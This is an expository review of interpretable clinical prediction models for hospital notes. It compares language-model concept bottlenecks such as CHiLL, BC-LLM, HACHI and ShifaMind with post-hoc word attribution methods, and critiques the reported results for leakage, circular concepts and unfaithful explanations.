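- whether the patient would die in hospital, judging by the first 48 hours of notes
- which of 12 labels, such as edema or fracture, applied to a chest x-ray report

For the first three tasks, the questions covered the ten most common billing codes. The researchers added two more, on whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. For the x-ray reports, a radiologist wrote 105 questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" The table gives the AUC for each kind of input.

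| Input to the final model | Diagnosis groups | Readmission | Death | X-ray labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actual billing codes | 0.798 | 0.645 | 0.697 | |
| Ten code questions, yes-or-no answers | 0.651 | 0.589 | 0.699 | |
| Ten code questions, probabilities | 0.705 | 0.614 | 0.752 | |
| All questions, yes-or-no answers | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| All questions, probabilities | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
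| Frequencies of 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| BERT trained on the task | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |

The language model's answers predicted readmission nearly as well as the actual billing codes did. The codes' large lead on diagnosis groups means little, because researchers had derived those groups from billing codes for an earlier study. Both models that read the text directly did better than the language model's answers on every task. Their lead on x-ray reports is probably inflated, because an automated program had produced the labels from the same reports, which often state the finding explicitly.

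Replacing the probabilities with yes-or-no answers lowered the AUC by between 0.023 and 0.088. The loss was largest for predicting death, where the comparison with actual codes is also the most interesting. The yes-or-no answers to the ten code questions predicted death as well as the codes did, and the probabilities predicted it better. The extra accuracy of the probabilities could reflect severity, uncertainty or leakage. Billing codes also contain errors, so some of the advantage could come from patients whom the model described more accurately than their codes did. (The confidence intervals for 0.752 and 0.697 overlap slightly, so there may be less to explain than the figures suggest.)

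### Reading the weights and the cases

The final model is a weighted sum, so McInerney and colleagues could compare its weights with medical knowledge. For readmission, hypertensive kidney disease had a large weight, as they expected. Coronary atherosclerosis was also a top feature, which made no clinical sense to them. It was not a top feature when they fitted the same kind of model to the actual codes, so they suspect that the language model's answers about it were poor. A hospital that used CHiLL because it lacked such codes could not have made this comparison, and might have concluded that coronary disease was driving its readmissions.

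A strange weight can also accurately describe the data. In the x-ray task, a dark area at the top of the lung counted against atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. It should count in favour, because it suggests air outside the lung, which can cause such a collapse. McInerney and colleagues speculate that radiologists who find this air, which can be an emergency, often don't look for atelectasis or don't report it. If so, the weight correctly reflects how radiologists write reports but is misleading about how the air relates to atelectasis.

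The radiologist had also marked which of the 105 questions should be relevant to each label. Ranking the questions by weight matched those judgements moderately well on average (AUC 0.67), but did worse than chance for lung opacity (0.29).

In one case, the model predicted edema, meaning fluid in the lungs, but the reference label was negative. The radiologist looked for the source of the apparent error. The features that contributed most were "alveolar filling process" and "alveolar fluid". Both described the report accurately, but they indicate pneumonia or another cause more often than edema. After reading the whole report, the radiologist decided that the patient did have edema and that the reference label was wrong.

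Here the predicted findings supported the model's diagnosis over the label, but they did not establish it, since they were compatible with several diagnoses. The researchers had also picked this case because edema looked plausible at first glance, so it does not indicate how often such a review would find the model right. In a second case, the model correctly predicted pneumonia and correctly detected consolidation, a typical sign of it, but its weight for consolidation was negative. A clinician would have missed this problem by checking only the diagnosis and the list of findings.

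### Questions that restate the outcome

McInerney and colleagues warn against using questions such as "Is the patient at risk of death?" in a model that predicts death. The answer would be an excellent predictor, and the weighted sum would show that the prediction depended on it, but the clinician would not know what in the record produced the language model's answer. The researchers recommend asking about things a clinician can verify by reading the record, such as an enlarged heart.

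The researchers' own question about life-threatening conditions comes close to asking about death directly. Adding it and the question about chronic illness raised the AUC for death from 0.752 to 0.806. When the researchers skipped the intermediate questions and asked the language model to predict death directly, the AUC was 0.816. They added the two questions together, so the table doesn't show their separate effects, but the question about life-threatening conditions surely accounts for most of the gain. With yes-or-no answers, the same two questions raised the AUC by only 0.02.

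This mistake is easy to make with depression because the diagnosis and one of its core symptoms share a name. A language model could answer "Is the patient depressed?" as a question about low mood this week or about major depressive disorder. In the second case, an output labelled "depressed mood" contains the diagnosis, so showing it as evidence for the diagnosis is circular.

### Letting the language model choose the questions

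A clinician may miss some of the right questions. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) also used the language model to propose the questions. Their method, BC-LLM, starts with a few questions and revises them one at a time. It drops a question, gives the language model a summary of what predicts the outcome in about half of the patients, and prompts it for replacements. It is more likely to accept a replacement that predicts the outcome well in the other patients. The method produces a collection of models, and a question that appears in most of them has more support in the data.

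The researchers tested whether BC-LLM finds the right questions by generating an artificial outcome for real MIMIC notes from five facts about each patient: drinking, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five facts. It also produced many variants of the smoking question that fit the data about equally well.

They then tried to improve a hospital's model for predicting which heart failure patients would be readmitted. The existing model used laboratory values and similar data and had an AUC of 0.60. Adding four questions about the notes raised it to 0.64, but with 500 test patients the 95% interval ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain could be due to chance. To measure plausibility, four clinicians rated how predictive each concept seemed, from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and the other methods' averaged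 2.1 or less. One of the concepts BC-LLM chose most often was a "complex medical history", which two clinicians could easily judge differently in the same patient.

In a later system, HACHI, clinicians review the questions after each round and change the instructions. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) used HACHI to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury. Each model was a weighted sum of five yes-or-no concepts.

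The first round reached an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of the five concepts was "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn about only from a CT scan, and the model was supposed to help them decide whether to do that scan. The team found that many of the children had come from another hospital already diagnosed. Another concept was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for level of consciousness, regardless of the child's score. The team removed the patients with earlier scans and required questions about the patient rather than the note, and the AUC fell to 0.90.

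The concept that restated the diagnosis was useful here because it made the model's reliance on transferred patients visible. A black-box model could have relied on the same patients, and its AUC of 0.92 would have looked like a success.

In the second round, a normal coma score in children aged two or older raised the predicted risk. The team then accepted a concept only if the sign of its weight matched the sign the language model predicted on medical grounds. This made the next model more plausible without lowering its AUC. However, it did not explain why the earlier weight had the wrong sign, and rejecting implausible weights can also hide problems in the data. Such weights are probably common. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) looked for concepts inside a language model that predicts death from hospital notes. Mentions of a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding, raised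 the predicted risk of death, as did mentions of palliative care. Some internal features responded only to the layout of the note.

The third HACHI model had sensible concepts and signs, but its AUC was 0.93 at one hospital campus and 0.71 at the other. Its most heavily weighted concept, loss of consciousness, distinguished patients well only at the first campus, which supplied three quarters of the data and received more serious cases. Giving both campuses equal weight raised the AUC at the second campus to 0.80 and the overall AUC to 0.91. The list of concepts would not have revealed this difference, so the model needed to be tested at each site even though its explanation was plausible.

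For kidney injury after surgery, three rounds raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.73. Most usefully, the clinicians pointed out that the questions covered the patient but not the type of operation. The final round made the definitions more precise, for example by replacing "sepsis" with an active systemic infection and giving examples. On patients from a later period, that round barely changed the AUC (0.77 before and 0.76 after), but precise questions are easier for a clinician to check.

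### Combining notes with measurements

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe form of lung failure that can follow pneumonia and other illnesses. To diagnose it, doctors must consider whether heart failure better explains the fluid in the lungs, so measurements alone are often not enough. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) studied 1,953 intensive care patients from MIMIC. A clinician who reviewed the patients' records judged that 1,030 of them had ARDS.

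Their first model predicted 14 concepts from measurements and diagnosis codes. Twelve were scores for the failure of the lungs, heart, kidneys and nervous system, and two described earlier lung disease. The second model added eight yes-or-no concepts that Llama-3, an open language model, extracted from the notes:

- pneumonia
- aspiration (inhaling food, fluid or vomit)
- pancreatitis
- cardiac arrest
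- lung injury from a blood transfusion
- heart failure
- cloudy areas in both lungs on an x-ray
- an overall impression that the patient had ARDS

The notes raised accuracy from 69% to 79%. The second model correctly classified 78% of the patients with ARDS that the first model had missed, and 29% of those the first model had wrongly diagnosed with ARDS. It also introduced new false positives, which the researchers put at 21%, among patients the first model had classified correctly. Missed cases fell from 77 to 22, while false positives rose from 46 to 55. Narain and colleagues consider this acceptable because a doctor can follow up a false positive, whereas a missed case delays treatment.

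In two of the case studies, the added concepts work as explanations because a doctor could look up each finding and would recognise its bearing on the diagnosis. One patient had failing organs but no severe history of lung disease, and the first model missed the ARDS. The notes added pneumonia and cloudy areas in both lungs, without heart failure. The first model wrongly diagnosed another patient with ARDS, and the notes revealed heart failure.

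The eighth concept, an impression of ARDS, differs from the others because it is the diagnosis itself. A screen that listed it among the reasons for an ARDS diagnosis would present one model's prediction as support for another's. The impression did not produce the whole improvement. When the researchers added one note concept at a time, accuracy was 73% with the impression and 76% with pneumonia. But the impression was strongly correlated with pneumonia and with the x-ray finding, so measuring its contribution would require testing the other seven concepts together without it.

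Narain and colleagues argue that concepts from the notes are less prone to leakage because doctors wrote the notes independently of the study's labels. However, the clinician who assigned the labels had read the notes, x-ray reports and heart scans. The discharge summaries, written at the end of the stay, may also state that the patient had ARDS. Using these notes is acceptable for finding past cases, which was the study's aim, but the results are not evidence that the model could diagnose ARDS in a patient who has just become ill.

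The researchers also computed the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues. Leakage about the diagnosis was similar in both models, and leakage between concepts was lower in the model with notes. These scores covered only the 14 concepts from the records, so they did not test the impression of ARDS.

The program often marked concepts as present when they were absent. It marked a concept as present if the language model answered yes for any chunk of the notes, a rule much like CHiLL's. Compared with expert labels, it found at least 92% of the patients with pneumonia, heart failure or pancreatitis. But only 56% of the patients it marked as having pneumonia had it, and the figures were 53% for heart failure and 24% for pancreatitis. For one patient, a false report of cardiac arrest made the second model miss ARDS that the first had caught.

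### Repairing an error without finding its cause

Narain and colleagues then took the patients whom each model had misclassified, replaced the values of the three concepts whose individual edits had corrected the most errors, and counted how many diagnoses became correct. They tried both the true value of each concept and its average among the training patients, which can be used when the true value is unknown.

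| Model | Replacement value | Missed cases repaired | False positives repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | True value | 24 of 77 | 40 of 46 |
| Without notes | Average | 26 of 77 | 40 of 46 |
| With notes | True value | 18 of 22 | 45 of 55 |
| With notes | Average | 17 of 22 | 10 of 55 |

In the model without notes, using the average value fixed as many errors as using the true value, or slightly more. The average contains no information about the individual patient, so using it cannot have fixed errors by correcting a false statement about that patient.

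For example, suppose the model gives a patient without ARDS a log-odds of 0.4, which is just enough for a diagnosis. Its output for lung failure is 0.9, which is correct, and the weight on that output is 2. Replacing 0.9 with an average of 0.5 lowers the log-odds by 0.8, to −0.4, so the model now correctly predicts no ARDS. But the edit changed a correct output to compensate for a mistake elsewhere, perhaps in another concept or in the weights.

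A clinician who tries edits until the diagnosis looks right could therefore blame the wrong concept. Showing that an output caused an error requires independent evidence that the output was wrong, and correcting the output must also change the diagnosis.

True values had a clear advantage over averages only for the false positives of the model with notes, where they repaired 45 errors and averages repaired 10. This fits the many false reports of pneumonia and other conditions in the note concepts. However, the obvious "true value" for the impression of ARDS is the clinician's own ARDS label, which the model is supposed to predict. In one case study, the researchers did repair a false positive by editing this concept. Any such repairs show that the model gives the right answer after someone has supplied that answer.

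The researchers repaired still more errors by also moving the other concepts in proportion to their correlation with the edited ones. With true values, this repaired all 77 errors of the model with notes. However, the method changes outputs that may have been correct, so it is even less informative about which output caused the error.

All of these counts leave out the patients whom the models had classified correctly. Lowering every patient's score far enough would correct all 46 of the first model's false positives, but the model would then miss every case of ARDS it had found. The study reports accuracies of up to 100% after interventions, but the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which patients to edit, so these figures don't estimate what a clinician could achieve. A fair test would let clinicians choose the edits without knowing the diagnoses, or apply the same rule to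 every patient, and would count any correct classifications that the edits made wrong.

### Concept scores beside fifty diagnoses

In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) took on a larger task, assigning 50 common diagnosis codes to the discharge summaries of 113,918 MIMIC admissions. ShifaMind displays scores for 160 concepts, which include symptoms (fever), test results (anemia), treatments (insulin) and chronic conditions (diabetes). The concept labels for training came from a keyword rule, which marked a concept as present if the word appeared at least once without a nearby negation such as "denies".

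ShifaMind first converts the note into a list of vectors H, one for each word or part of a word, and a summary vector t of 768 numbers. It computes the displayed concept scores from the summary:

ĉ = σ(W꜀t + b꜀)

The diagnosis takes a separate route:

1. Z = attention(E, H)
2. p = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z₁₆₀) / 160
3. g = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁[t; p] + b₁) + b₂)
4. z = LayerNorm(g ⊙ p)
5. code scores = W_d z + b_d

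E contains one learned query per concept. Step 1 uses each query to form a weighted mixture of the word vectors. Step 2 averages the 160 mixtures into one vector p, also of 768 numbers. Step 3 uses t and p to compute a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 for each position in p. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.) Step 4 multiplies p by the gate, position by position, and rescales the result. Step 5 computes a weighted sum for each of the 50 codes.

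None of these five steps uses the displayed scores ĉ, so changing "fever" from 0.9 to 0 would leave all 50 code scores unchanged. Sved and Lu acknowledge that the diagnosis does not use these scores, although they describe the system as a concept bottleneck that provides "concept-mediated explanations".

Sved and Lu argue that the diagnosis depends on p, which comes from concept queries, and that no direct path bypasses it. If p were zero, every note would get the same code scores. But p can contain almost anything in the note, because each query can draw on every word. The queries start out with the names of concepts, but nothing in the training objective requires the fever query to keep detecting fever. Averaging then mixes all 160 together. Sved and Lu caution that they have not validated the queries as detectors of the named concepts.

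One experiment suggests that the concept queries matter only modestly. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 50 codes. The full system scored 0.712, about the same as LAAT, a strong earlier system without concepts (0.711). When the researchers removed the concept queries from the diagnosis by replacing p with the note's summary vector t, macro-F1 fell only to 0.689.

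They also used the same language model to build a strict bottleneck, which predicted the codes from only the 160 displayed scores. Its macro-F1 was 0.164.

### What ShifaMind's interpretability measures count

Sved and Lu compared ShifaMind with the strict bottleneck on three measures of interpretability, and ShifaMind scored higher on all of them.

| Measure | ShifaMind | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
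| Concept-supported true positive rate | 0.704 | 0.147 |
| Concept-conditioned recall | 0.836 | 0.361 |
| Concept influence magnitude | 1.314 | 0.645 |

The first measure is the share of true diagnoses that the system both predicts and accompanies with at least one correctly displayed relevant concept. ShifaMind predicted 0.761 of true diagnoses, with or without such a concept, and the strict bottleneck predicted 0.162. Dividing the measure by these shares shows that in both systems roughly nine in ten correctly predicted diagnoses came with such a concept, so nearly all of ShifaMind's advantage comes from finding more diagnoses. A side output can also score perfectly, because the measure only requires the concept and the diagnosis to appear together, even if neither affects the other.

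The "relevant" concepts are the five most strongly correlated with each code in the training data. For high cholesterol, they are aspirin, hypertension, coronary, bypass surgery and diabetes. These often appear in the notes of patients with high cholesterol, but a doctor would not accept aspirin as evidence of the condition. One of the five concepts for the hypertension code is hypertension itself.

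In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in models that predict diagnoses from CT scans. One phrase about calcium deposits in the arteries was the top-ranked observation for 20 different diagnoses, including urinary tract infection and major depression. The phrase is probably a marker of age or general ill health. When they limited the models for 86 diagnoses to evidence that clinicians had specified, the average AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 without the limit. At least on those scans, the models were no less accurate on average without the irrelevant observations.

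Concept-conditioned recall is the share of true diagnoses that a system finds among notes in which the keyword rule detects a relevant concept. It measures diagnostic performance on those notes and does not use the system's own concept scores, so a black box such as LAAT could be assessed the same way.

Concept influence magnitude measures how much a small change in the input to the final step changes a diagnosis. That input is the displayed scores in the strict bottleneck, but the unlabelled vector p in ShifaMind. Measuring the influence of the displayed scores instead leaves the strict bottleneck's value at 0.645 and makes ShifaMind's exactly zero.

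A fourth test is more informative. Sved and Lu took correctly predicted diagnoses, masked every mention of the five relevant concepts in the note, and ran the system again. In the 917 cases where the note mentioned at least one of these concepts, the probability of the diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, while the probabilities of the patient's other diagnoses fell by 0.020. The prediction evidently depends on these words. But the test edits the note, so it doesn't show whether the displayed scores describe that dependence correctly. A black box that had learned to recognise the word "hypertension" would probably pass too.

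Like other side outputs, ShifaMind's scores can still give a coder reason to doubt a code. For example, the system might assign acute respiratory failure while correctly scoring shortness of breath, low oxygen and ventilation as absent.

The concept list also limits what ShifaMind can explain about depression. Its 50 codes include one for depression, which it predicts with an F1 of 0.799. Its concepts include "depression", "insomnia" and "fatigue", but not low mood, loss of interest, guilt or suicidal thoughts. The most relevant concept is the name of the diagnosis, so a coder who sees "depression" next to the depression code learns only that the word probably occurs in the note. Gout, palliative care and several other codes have the same problem.

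### Whether strict bottlenecks fail on hospital notes

If a strict bottleneck really reduced macro-F1 from about 0.71 to 0.16, it would be too inaccurate to use for this task. Sved and Lu attribute the drop to the narrow concept layer, which compresses 768 numbers into 160, and to the weak training signal that passes back through it.

Narrowness seems an unlikely explanation, because 160 outputs are ample for the 50 answers the system has to produce. The training objective also gave much more weight to the diagnoses than to the concept labels (2.0 against 0.3), so the outputs could have drifted towards whatever predicted the codes, as in other jointly trained models. Many of the concepts also practically name a code, so a system that had learned only to detect the words "gout" and "diabetes" should do well on the corresponding codes.

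A weak training signal is a more plausible explanation. Sved and Lu measured how strongly the code scores responded to small changes in the note's summary vector, and the response was about 39 times weaker in the strict bottleneck than in ShifaMind. Training uses these same sensitivities to adjust the language model. The strict bottleneck had the same learning rate and five passes through the data as ShifaMind, so it may not have finished learning. More training, or teaching the concepts before the codes, might have helped a good deal. Sved and Lu also ran each system only once.

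The fixed cut-off of 0.5 probably made the result look worse, since the strict bottleneck predicted only 16% of true diagnoses. But the cut-off does not explain the failure, because the AUC, which doesn't depend on it, was also far lower.

Other experiments on hospital data found much smaller losses.

| Study and task | AUC with concepts | AUC of a comparable model without a concept layer |
|---|---|---|
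| McInerney and colleagues, readmission | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| McInerney and colleagues, death | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| McInerney and colleagues, diagnosis groups | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| McInerney and colleagues, x-ray labels | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Narain and colleagues, ARDS | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sved and Lu, 50 codes | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The comparison for ARDS is the most favourable, but the ordinary network also received the language model's eight concepts, so the comparison does not show what a model could learn from the full notes. McInerney and colleagues used only 12 questions for the first three tasks and an old language model for all four. HACHI's brain injury model reached 0.91 with only five yes-or-no concepts, but it was not compared with a black-box model and predicted a single diagnosis. Strict bottlenecks on hospital notes generally seem to reduce accuracy somewhat, but the collapse in the ShifaMind study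 looks like a fault of the baseline used there.

Newer language models can extract far more from a note. *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B to write questions for predicting death in intensive care. Each model proposed 20 questions for each of 1,000 notes, and the researchers merged duplicates and kept the 50 with the highest total importance. Each model then answered the questions for every patient, and a smaller language model predicted death from the answers alone. With Llama, the best AUC was 0.860, compared with 0.889 for the best model that read the full admission notes. With Qwen, it was 0.869, compared with 0.882.

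This loss is much smaller than in most of the earlier experiments, but the system is less transparent. The answers are free text, and the answer to a question such as "what is the patient's physical exam status?" can include a whole paragraph. Another question is what the patient's primary diagnosis is. The final step is a language model instead of a weighted sum, so a user can see which answers went in but not how each one affected the prediction, as K and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest giving each question its own small network and adding up the results, which would restore that information.

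Between 40% and 50% of the answers were "N/A", meaning the note lacked the information or the question did not apply. A clinician can at least see these gaps, which a score of 0 in a weighted sum would hide.

Another way to lose less information is to use far more concepts. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8.4 billion parameters, has a layer of 33,732 medical concepts, each with a score between 0 and 1. No clinician could review them all, so someone would have to select the few that matter for a given patient. Such a layer also does not guarantee useful corrections. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which examined this model, concludes that methods based on a language model's internal workings cannot correct its errors, even when its internal representations are nearly perfect.

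## Comparison with post-hoc attribution

Post-hoc attribution explains a trained classifier's prediction by scoring each word in the text for how much it raised or lowered that prediction. The scores usually appear as highlights on the text. The method needs no symptom labels and no change to the classifier, so researchers often use it when a clinical model has no symptom outputs.

### Four ways to score words

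LIME makes many copies of a text with some of the words removed and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's score from the words that remain, with copies that resemble the original counting for more. The weights in that sum are the word scores. *Explainable AI-driven depression detection from social media using natural language processing* (Hameed, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) applies LIME to 28 combinations of text features and classifiers. It compares the highlighted words with psychological research on how depressed people write, which tests the plausibility of the explanations but not their faithfulness to the classifier.

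Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n words of a text, and v(S) is the classifier's score when only the words in the set S are present. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The Shapley value of word i is therefore the average change in the score from adding it to the words before it, taken over all orderings. A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values for anything longer than a sentence or two.

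Integrated gradients uses the numbers by which a neural network represents each word. It starts from a baseline b, such as a blank text, and moves in a straight line to the numbers x of the real text. Along the way it adds up how fast the score f responds to each number:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Many networks already compute attention weights. The network gives each position in the text a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to average its internal vectors. Many papers show these weights by highlighting the text. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show that a word counted against the diagnosis.

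### A patient who denies sadness

Suppose that a depression classifier gives these scores to four versions of an invented note:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.2 |
| "sad" | 0.8 |
| "denies" | 0.2 |
| "denies" and "sad" | 0.3 |

"Sad" raises the score by 0.6 if it is added first and by 0.1 if it is added after "denies", so its Shapley value is the average, +0.35. "Denies" has no effect if it is added first and lowers the score by 0.5 if it is added after "sad", so its value is −0.25. The two values sum to 0.1, the difference between the score for the full note and the score with neither word.

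A highlight would mark "sad" as support for depression even though the patient denies sadness. It correctly reflects that "sad" raises the classifier's score on average, but a busy reader could easily take it as a statement about the patient, especially if the display shows only the words that raised the score.

The other methods can give different numbers for the same four scores. Integrated gradients also gives +0.35 and −0.25 if the score varies between the four versions in the simplest smooth way. LIME gives "sad" a value from +0.35 down to +0.10, and "denies" a value from −0.25 down to −0.50, depending on how heavily it discounts copies that differ from the original. Deleting "sad" from the note lowers the score by 0.10.

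A symptom predictor that handles denials would output something like "low mood 0.1". This is a claim about the patient, which the clinician can check against the note. If the output were 0.9, the clinician could reject it just as easily. However, the output doesn't show which words produced it, so in a 2,000-word discharge summary the clinician has to find the relevant sentence.

| | Word attribution | Symptom outputs in a bottleneck |
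|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Which words moved the score? | Which symptom values produced the diagnosis? |
| What it is exact about | The total: Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to the difference from the baseline | The step from symptom values to diagnosis |
| What a clinician can check | Whether the highlighted words bear on the diagnosis | Whether the patient has each symptom, and whether the symptoms suffice |
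| Need for symptom labels | None | Usually, unless a language model supplies the symptom values |
| Use on an existing model | Yes, though some methods need its internal values | No, because the diagnosis has to pass through the symptoms |

A designer can add symptom scores to an existing model as a side output, but the scores then no longer describe any step of the diagnosis exactly. ShifaMind, for example, reports such scores alongside its codes.

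### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention on a range of tasks, two of which used MIMIC discharge summaries. One was to recognise summaries with a diabetes code, and the other was to tell chronic from acute anemia. The main model was an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order, so its vector for one word can carry information from all the others.

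"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance, as they should if attention explains a prediction. On the two hospital tasks, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only 0.38 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was 0.68 to 0.81. The difference is probably because the LSTM mixes information across words, so a highlight on "sad" may reflect a vector that also contains information from "denies".

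Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different attention should lead to a different prediction. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the score by no more than 0.01. On most tasks they often found very different weights that gave practically the same prediction. But for summaries that the model classified as diabetic, changing the weights did change the prediction. They suspect that a few words identify diabetes almost by themselves. If so, attention is most trustworthy for notes that more or less state the diagnosis, where clinicians least need an explanation.

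Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on five hospital tasks, with similar results. They also replaced the learned attention weights with weights from a logistic regression on word counts. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission and from 0.83 to 0.80 for death within a year, although the highlights often changed considerably. The logistic regression alone reached 0.70 and 0.82. Its word weights fully describe the model, so on these tasks a hospital could have had nearly the same accuracy without needing post-hoc explanation.

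Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas in a real model a trained component computes them. Finding alternative weights is also easy when there are about 2,000 to adjust and only one score to preserve. They therefore trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words, which was harder but still possible. One such model kept the original F1 of 0.775 on diabetes, although its attention differed from the original by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69.

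They then checked whether the original weights contain useful information by passing them to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On diabetes, this network reached an F1 of 0.40 with equal weights and 0.75 with the original attention weights. Weights from a more extreme copying model gave only 0.50. (On anemia, the copying model's weights worked as well as the originals, but they had also stayed closer to them.)

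The original weights therefore highlight words that help to predict diabetes. They don't establish that the model made a particular prediction because of those words, since another model can make the same predictions while highlighting other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, but argue that attention may still be useful to people who want a plausible explanation rather than a faithful one. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) likewise found attention to be a noisy guide to importance. In many cases, gradients predicted the effect of altering a weight better than the size of the weight did.

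### Deletion tests

Researchers commonly test the faithfulness of word scores by deleting words. They remove the highest-scoring word, then the next, and so on until all N words have gone, and average the drop in the model's output f:

comprehensiveness = (1/N) × Σ [ f(full text) − f(text without its top i words) ]

The sum runs from i = 1 to N. A high value means that the top-ranked words mattered. A companion measure, sufficiency, removes the lowest-scoring words first and should be low.

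In the invented note, removing "sad" first lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.2, and then removing "denies" leaves it at 0.2, so comprehensiveness is 0.10. Removing "denies" first raises the score to 0.8, and then removing "sad" lowers it to 0.2, so comprehensiveness is −0.20. Ranking "sad" first therefore gives the best possible result for this note, which shows that an explanation can pass a deletion test perfectly and still highlight a symptom that the patient denies.

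Deletion scores are also hard to compare between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) shows this with two small models that each add up four features, one with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and the other with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weights explain each model perfectly, but the first model scores 0.75 on comprehensiveness and the second 0.90, only because the second relies on fewer features. On one set of real texts, the highest score any ranking could achieve averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first but poor for the second.

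Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each result between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared unscaled results across models. Comparing a symptom bottleneck with an ordinary classifier through a deletion test would need the same correction, since a bottleneck may well depend on fewer words.

### Highlights for diagnosis codes

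Medical coding has some of the best data for testing word-level explanations on hospital notes, because coders have to find the passage that supports each code. In *MDACE* (2023), professional coders marked these passages in records from 302 hospital admissions. Attention often captured only part of a marked passage. For a bypass operation, the coders marked a phrase describing which arteries the surgeon had joined, but attention selected only "mammary". For aortic stenosis, it selected "Sj", perhaps an abbreviation for a St. Jude artificial valve.

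*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) compared attention, gradient and deletion-based methods, including LIME and SHAP, on these records. Individual methods were often unreliable, but they rarely failed on the same words, so the researchers multiplied each word's attention weight by the size of its gradient score. The combination, AttInGrad, matched the coders' passages better than every other method.

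They also trained a coding model to give the same predictions when about 90% of the text was hidden, to teach it to ignore irrelevant words. With AttInGrad, this model matched the coders' passages about as well as a model that had learned from such passages directly. Its sufficiency score was also half as high (lower is better), but this compares differently trained models and is meaningful only with the rescaling just described. Neither factor in AttInGrad can be negative, so its highlights, like those of attention, do not show whether a word supports a code or counts against it.

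How well such highlights score depends heavily on the standard. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, found that the best of these models, again with AttInGrad, highlighted at least one of the coders' words in roughly 80% of cases, but rarely the exact passage. In about half of the complete misses, the highlighted words still referred to the same thing as the coders' passage, such as "obesity" and "obese". *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) reports almost no exact matches for the attention weights of three coding models, and concludes that their explanations do not align with human ones. The 80% overlap is good enough for a coder who only needs to know where to look in a long document, but the near absence of exact matches is a reason not to treat the highlighted words as a complete explanation.

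Agreement with coders measures plausibility. Beckh and colleagues also included codes that the model had failed to predict, so those highlights cannot explain a decision to assign the code.

*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) instead uses 8,922 linear models, one for each code, to imitate a coding network. They reproduced the network's outputs on new notes far better than an ordinary logistic regression did. But a linear model can match the network's outputs while relying on different words. If "insulin" and "diabetic" nearly always occur together, the network may rely on one and the linear model on the other.

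Word scores can also be fragile. *DARE* (2023) reports that small, deliberately chosen word substitutions could change the attributions of medical text classifiers, for example on drug reviews.

### Identical scores and opposite behavior

Even exact Shapley values do not determine how a model will respond to a change in the text. The table adds a second invented classifier to the first.

| Words present | First classifier | Second classifier |
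|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "sad" | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| "denies" | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| "denies" and "sad" | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both classifiers score the full note 0.30, and in both the Shapley values are +0.35 for "sad" and −0.25 for "denies". But deleting "sad" lowers the first classifier's score to 0.20 and raises the second's to 0.35. A clinician who saw only the attributions could not tell which would happen.

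Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result of this kind. It covers every attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

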